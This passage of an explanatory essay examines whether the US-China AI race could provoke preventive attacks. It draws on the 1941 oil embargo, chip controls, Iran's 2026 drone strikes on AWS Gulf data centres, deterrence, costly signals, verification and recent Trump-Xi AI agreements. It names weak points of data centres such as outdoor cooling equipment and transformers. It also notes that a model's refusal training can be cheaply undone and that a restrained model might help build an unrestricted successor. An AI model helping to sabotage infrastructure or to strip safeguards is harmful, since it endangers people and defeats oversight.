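Historians disagree about how much of this the embargo explains. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that economic pressure was central, because states become more likely to fight when they expect to lose trade they depend on. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) starts much earlier, with army officers who concluded from the First World War that Japan needed an empire that could supply all its own resources. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and on 2 July 1941, weeks before the freeze,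 its leaders agreed to advance southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

Japan's navy also had a reason to fight soon that had little to do with oil. The United States was building so many ships that the Japanese navy expected its strength to fall from about 70% of the American navy's in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. The United States also wanted Japan to leave China, which the Japanese army refused to do. So the embargo probably explains why Japan attacked in 1941 better than it explains why the two countries were enemies.

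It is also unclear whether Roosevelt meant to stop all the oil. Some historians think he wanted to keep some sales going and that officials below him applied the freeze more strictly than he intended. A government can therefore put more pressure on a rival than its leader intends.

### Are chip controls like the oil embargo?

Current American controls leave China much better off than Japan was in 1941. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying its most advanced AI chips, and in December 2024 it restricted their access to high-bandwidth memory. But it has since relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200 chips, and Beijing responded by limiting imports of them, which Japan would not have done with oil.

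Chips also last longer than oil. Japan's ships burned fuel every day, so its leaders could estimate when they would no longer be able to fight. A Chinese data centre can keep using its chips for years after an embargo. China would fall behind a rival that kept adding new chips, but it would have no fixed deadline for acting.

The MATCH Act's ban on servicing would make the controls more like the oil embargo. Suppose China has 100 imported lithography machines. If the United States and its allies only stop selling new ones, China keeps about 100 for many years. If they also stop repairing the old ones, and a fifth of those left break down each year, China has 80 after one year, 51 after three and 33 after five. These numbers are invented, and Chinese engineers would surely learn to repair some of the machines. But a government that saw its chip industry shrinking would have more reason to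 act quickly than one whose industry was growing too slowly.

War would also do less to solve China's problem. Japan could hope to seize oil fields and get them working again, but China would still need foreign suppliers to run TSMC's factories if it captured them. And Japan's enemies had no nuclear weapons in 1941. Chip controls on their own therefore seem unlikely to cause a war, unless Beijing came to believe that China's survival depended on superintelligence and that the controls would keep it from ever catching up.

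### China's alternative to force

Japan's main export to the United States was raw silk, and American companies had just begun selling nylon, which could replace it. China's exports are much harder to replace. They include rare earths, which go into powerful magnets such as those in chipmaking machines, and gallium, which goes into radar and other electronics.

China has repeatedly restricted such exports during disputes with the United States. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its chip controls, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America. After President Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and shortages interrupted production at some car factories in the United States and Europe. That October China announced much broader controls that would also have covered some foreign products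 containing Chinese rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. It is unclear whether the minerals influenced this decision, since Nvidia had also lobbied for it. Still, China has found a way to hurt the United States over chips without attacking anyone. This option will weaken as America and its allies open their own refineries. If they tighten chip controls at the same time, Beijing may have fewer choices between giving in and using force.

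### What happened to data centres in the Gulf?

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit facilities run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS said drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE and another landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. One site lost 14 racks of servers, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

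Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain disabled banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes them as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but no outsider has established whether the strikes affected military computing. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making commercial data centres serve its military as well.

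AWS divides each region into at least three zones, so that if one fails, the others can take over. The zones in a region are all within 100 km of each other, as Kelvin Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge*. This arrangement works well against a fire or a power cut, which rarely affects two zones at once. But an attacker can choose to hit several, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* finds that customers' standard backup plans failed when two of the three UAE zones were lost at the same time.

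In April the Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon site in Bahrain. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility but didn't name the company. On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain data hub with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reports that they called this retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power plant that Iran was building. Neither Amazon nor the two governments confirmed the July strike, and BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reports that AWS's Bahrain region was already offline.

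AWS stopped billing customers in the damaged regions and told them to move their work elsewhere. In September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already restarted in other regions, using backups or copying the data they could still reach.

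The UAE had planned to build its largest AI project on a single campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but officials will now probably spread most of the data centres around the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and sites underground or inside mountains. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the project's first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned.

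### Would China bomb a data centre in Texas?

The Gulf strikes show that fairly cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action for more than six months. Sam Winter-Levy notes that an attacker can shut down a whole site without hitting the servers, by destroying some of the cooling equipment, which usually stands outside. The strikes also destroyed computing capacity much more thoroughly than information, so an AI company with backups could resume work only as fast as its remaining chips allowed.

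The strikes show much less about whether one nuclear power would attack another's data centres. The United States was already bombing Iran, so Iran had less to lose by retaliating than China would have by starting a war. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. Iran also wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, as far as anyone knows, and its strikes didn't noticeably slow the development of the best models.

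A better comparison is a war already under way between the United States and China, perhaps over Taiwan. Chinese commanders might then see an American data centre used to help choose targets as an ordinary military objective. The Gulf strikes make this easier to imagine, though attacking the American mainland would still carry a much greater risk of nuclear retaliation than attacking Bahrain.

In peacetime, sabotage is the more plausible danger to American data centres. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled deep into the country in lorries. A foreign agent could attack a data centre's cooling equipment or power supply in a similar way. Large electrical transformers are an especially good target because a replacement can take two years or more to arrive. But the United States would investigate such an attack intensively, and if China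 were responsible, it couldn't count on staying anonymous.

### One huge site or many small ones?

Concentrating computing power in one place makes it easy to find and destroy. Suppose a country can build 5 gigawatts of data centres either as one campus or as 50 sites of 100 megawatts each. An attacker can make ten strikes, each with an 80% chance of disabling its target. If one successful strike is enough to shut down the campus, the country will almost certainly lose all 5 gigawatts. If the capacity is spread across 50 sites, the attacker will disable eight of them on average, or 16% of the total.

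If the attacker has 100 strikes but has found only half of the small sites, it can hit each of those four times and disable nearly all of them. The country keeps the other half, and extra missiles would not change that because the attacker doesn't know where those data centres are.

Real campuses are less fragile than this because they contain many buildings and may have several power supplies. Dispersed sites may also be less independent than they look. If all 50 relied on the same electricity grid or software, one act of sabotage could stop them all.

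Hiding data centres is harder than spreading them out. Satellites would probably see all 50 of these data centres. To keep each one below the roughly 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect, the country would need more than 500 sites, each with its own staff and cooling. It would also have to move enormous amounts of data between them, which would slow training a large model.

Spreading computing power across many sites protects it from attack but also makes it harder to monitor. A rival could watch one campus closely and might be reassured by seeing little activity there, but it would struggle to keep track of 500 small sites and would have more reason to fear what was happening there. For now, American companies are mostly building campuses of a gigawatt or more, so their largest projects will remain easy to see and fairly easy to damage.

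## What could reduce the incentive to strike?

A government considering an attack on a rival's AI programme has to judge whether the attack would work, how the rival would respond, and what would happen without an attack. The rival can try to influence each judgement. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller of RAND groups the ways to do this into protecting, threatening and reassuring.

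### Making attacks fail or cost more

Protection includes intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening likely targets, and keeping spare capacity so that losing one site matters less. A country has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still unprotected. Mueller also notes that poor odds won't deter an attack that costs almost nothing. If a cyberattack costs $10 million and success would be worth $10 billion, it is worth trying even with a 1 in 500 chance of success, unless the attacker fears retaliation.

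The threat of retaliation works best against large, obvious attacks. China couldn't bomb data centres in Texas anonymously, but it might hope to get away with sabotage. Mueller therefore favours getting better at tracing covert attacks, which makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who doesn't attack. The retaliation would also have to hurt more than the original attack, because a country losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI in exchange for similar damage to the leader's.

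Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy focuses on protecting the United States rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. In nuclear strategy, a country with second-strike capability can ride out an attack instead of firing at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

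Rideout would be useful whether AGI arrives soon, late or never. An American government that expected to survive a Chinese breakthrough would also have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres. But Rideout would do much less to ease China's fear of an American superintelligence. It might even increase that fear, because a well-protected project would be harder for China to sabotage later.

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts, so he advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. Washington would find this hard because AI companies get more attention on the subject than the government does, and they want to impress investors. Better information might also help. Players in RAND's game about a Chinese crash programme wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage.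 But if it did, knowing this would increase the incentive to strike.

### Making promises believable

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. An American promise not to use superintelligence against China would be even harder to believe, because of the commitment problem.

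In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. By restraint they mean not threatening another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy. They identify two main difficulties:

- **The power-shift problem.** A penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. For example, a deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of America's current annual output, but would be only 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger.
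- **The type-shift problem.** A government's intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because the existing ones acquire a taste for dominance once they can have it.

A promise alone is easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, which are actions that make a promise more believable because the United States would lose something by taking them or by breaking the promise afterwards. They also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make breaking the promise impossible.

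| Kind of measure | How it works | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking the promise later would be costly | A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China |
| Sunk costs | The United States pays now, whatever it does later | Funding research on making AI systems obey limits | An aggressive government would pay too |
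| Instalment costs | The United States keeps paying, whatever it does | Funding that research every year | The same |
| Reducible costs | The United States pays now but recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Placing AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them | The chips might be worth much less than world domination |
| Foreclosure guarantees | The United States can no longer do what it promised not to do | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | China couldn't be sure that there were no other weapons |

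A small example shows why spending money isn't enough to reassure China. Suppose a Chinese attack would do 10 units of harm to the United States, and world domination is worth 20 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Either government would spend 1 unit to prevent the attack, so China couldn't tell from the spending which kind it faces. If breaking a promise not to seek domination carried a penalty of 5, an aggressive government would still gain 15 by breaking it. If the penalty were above 20, even an aggressive government would keep its word, and China wouldn't need to know its intentions.

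A penalty that large is hard to arrange. The law on consulting Congress, for instance, would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-run weapons might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Chips held abroad look more promising, because American companies could keep using them remotely while the host country kept the power to destroy them. But the host would have to destroy them before the United States took them back by force.

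Foreclosure guarantees would be much stronger if they worked. For example, developers could train AI systems to refuse any request to threaten another country's survival. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training. China would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret AI system without these limits. Even a system that refused to attack China might help with ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the limits.

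Complete reassurance therefore seems out of reach, but it may not be necessary. In the first worked example, a 20% chance of subjugation made China willing to accept up to a 12% risk of nuclear war. If American restraint halved the chance of subjugation to 10%, China would accept a risk of at most 7.5%. America's promise of restraint might also need to last only until China caught up.

Patell and Guest focus on American promises and leave open how China could make similar ones. This is a large gap because the United States would be just as frightened by a Chinese breakthrough, and would find it hard to justify restricting itself if China did not do the same.

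### Making the lead smaller or sharing it

Governments wouldn't need to make such demanding promises if nobody was about to gain a decisive advantage. Keeping the United States and China roughly equal in AI would be one way to prevent such an advantage. If neither ever had a monopoly, neither would have the reasons to attack from the earlier comparison of long and short monopolies.

However, if China were catching up against America's wishes, Washington might be tempted to act before its lead disappeared. It would be less tempted if it had agreed to let China catch up in return for something, such as inspections. American policy currently aims to keep China from catching up. CNAS's study recommends talking to China about AGI but also making sure that American technology doesn't help China develop AI. Moving chip factories out of Taiwan would remove one possible target without making the two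 countries any more equal.

Slowing the leader down could also narrow the gap. Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that American law make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese developers didn't wait, they could gain up to about 75 days on the Americans with each generation and close a seven-month gap in three generations. By Powell's reasoning, a slower shift in power also leaves more time for concessions.

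Beijing would have to believe that the Americans were really waiting and that no government laboratory was continuing the work in secret. The rule could also give China a deadline. If Beijing learned that a much stronger American model existed and would start helping to build its successor in 75 days, it might see those days as its last chance to act.

Joint development would go further. Mueller mentions collaboration between American and Chinese companies, and adds that even a project limited to America and its allies might reassure China if the allies could restrain America. But sharing technology also makes the other side more capable, including in its ability to attack.

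In 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. It wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two never agreed. A leader in AI would face the same difficulty, because one side has to give up an advantage before knowing that the arrangement works.

### Could anyone verify a limit on AI?

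The two countries could instead agree on limits, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, and let inspectors check for cheating. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need to examine models and code closely. But because AI is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, such an inspection could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

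Nuclear technology is much easier to inspect than AI, because an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A country would have to reveal so much to AI inspectors that it would probably prefer to compete.

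They propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Members might put cryptographic markers in military systems, use different chips for them, or develop them on separate networks. They would share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate rules for nuclear exports, works in a similar way.

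Governments have created such differences before, though usually for other reasons. At first, American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites. By the 1970s, missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart.

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could insist on the markers, and companies don't want to be shut out of a market. The American chemical industry, for example, supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost the industry $600 million a year.

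The cartel could make AI-guided missiles or drones easier to count, but it would do less to ease fears of superintelligence. A rival worried about an intelligence explosion fears the general-purpose model, which may run in an ordinary commercial data centre with nothing to mark it as military. Vaynman and Volpe also say that their scheme would work only if AGI did not give its first owner a massive advantage in a pre-emptive attack, because otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too strong. This means the cartel would be easiest to set up when states had the least incentive to strike first.

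The more a cheater could gain before getting caught, the better inspections would have to be. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. The project would then have a 26% chance of staying hidden for six months (0.8⁶) and a 7% chance of staying hidden for a year. If a six-month lead isn't decisive, the agreement could survive with inspections this good. If AI research became so fast that six months were enough to win, even quite good inspections would do little to reassure a worried government.

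### When does openness calm a rival?

Most of these proposals require governments to reveal more about their AI, which, as Delaney warned, could backfire if a rival learned something alarming.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that an American company is within a year of superintelligence, and would attack if it put the chance above 20%. Without inspections, it would attack. Inspections that revealed the truth would cut the risk of an attack from 100% to 30%, because Beijing would then attack only if the company really was that close.

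Now suppose Beijing is more patient and would attack only above 50%. Without inspections, it would do nothing. With them, there is a 30% chance that they confirm its fears and it attacks. Inspections therefore make an attack much less likely in the first case but more likely in the second. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that openness helps most when a rival is already close to attacking on weak evidence.

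The kind of information shared also matters. Learning how an American safety test works would give China little help in planning an attack, but learning the layout of a data centre's cooling system could be very useful. Attempts to reassure rivals can also reveal more than a government intends. Patell and Guest suggest more congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that result from AI, but warn that the new rules might lead rivals to think such weapons were coming.

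It is probably safer to start sharing information while superintelligence still looks some way off. Early inspections are more likely to bring reassuring news, and the two countries would have time to negotiate if the news was bad.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The written commitments so far are modest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on President Trump's visit to Beijing in May records that he and President Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to CNAS, they also discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

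The clearest commitments came after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They scheduled the next round of talks for November. The main difference in wording is that the White House called AI of any kind "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

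Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an official Chinese account, says they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship they had described in May.

Trump and Xi also reportedly agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is based on what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

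Trump's own remarks have sometimes seemed at odds with his officials' efforts to agree on AI guardrails with China. On the morning of the September summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Xi said the same day that AI should always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts Trump's public position with his officials' actions. Bessent had just proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

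An incident channel could prevent some mistaken retaliation. If an American training run failed mysteriously, for example, Washington could ask Beijing about it before retaliating. China might lie, but it might also have evidence that someone else was responsible. The channel would work only if the other side answered, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

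Keeping humans involved would also do little to stop a deliberate preventive attack, because frightened leaders would order it themselves. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel settles the dispute over technology. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls remained major points of disagreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American restrictions on AI chips as a test of the improved relationship.

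In September, Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them. Such a ban would let American and Chinese inspectors practise checking each other's AI while a mistake would do much less harm, though it wouldn't remove the fear of superintelligence.
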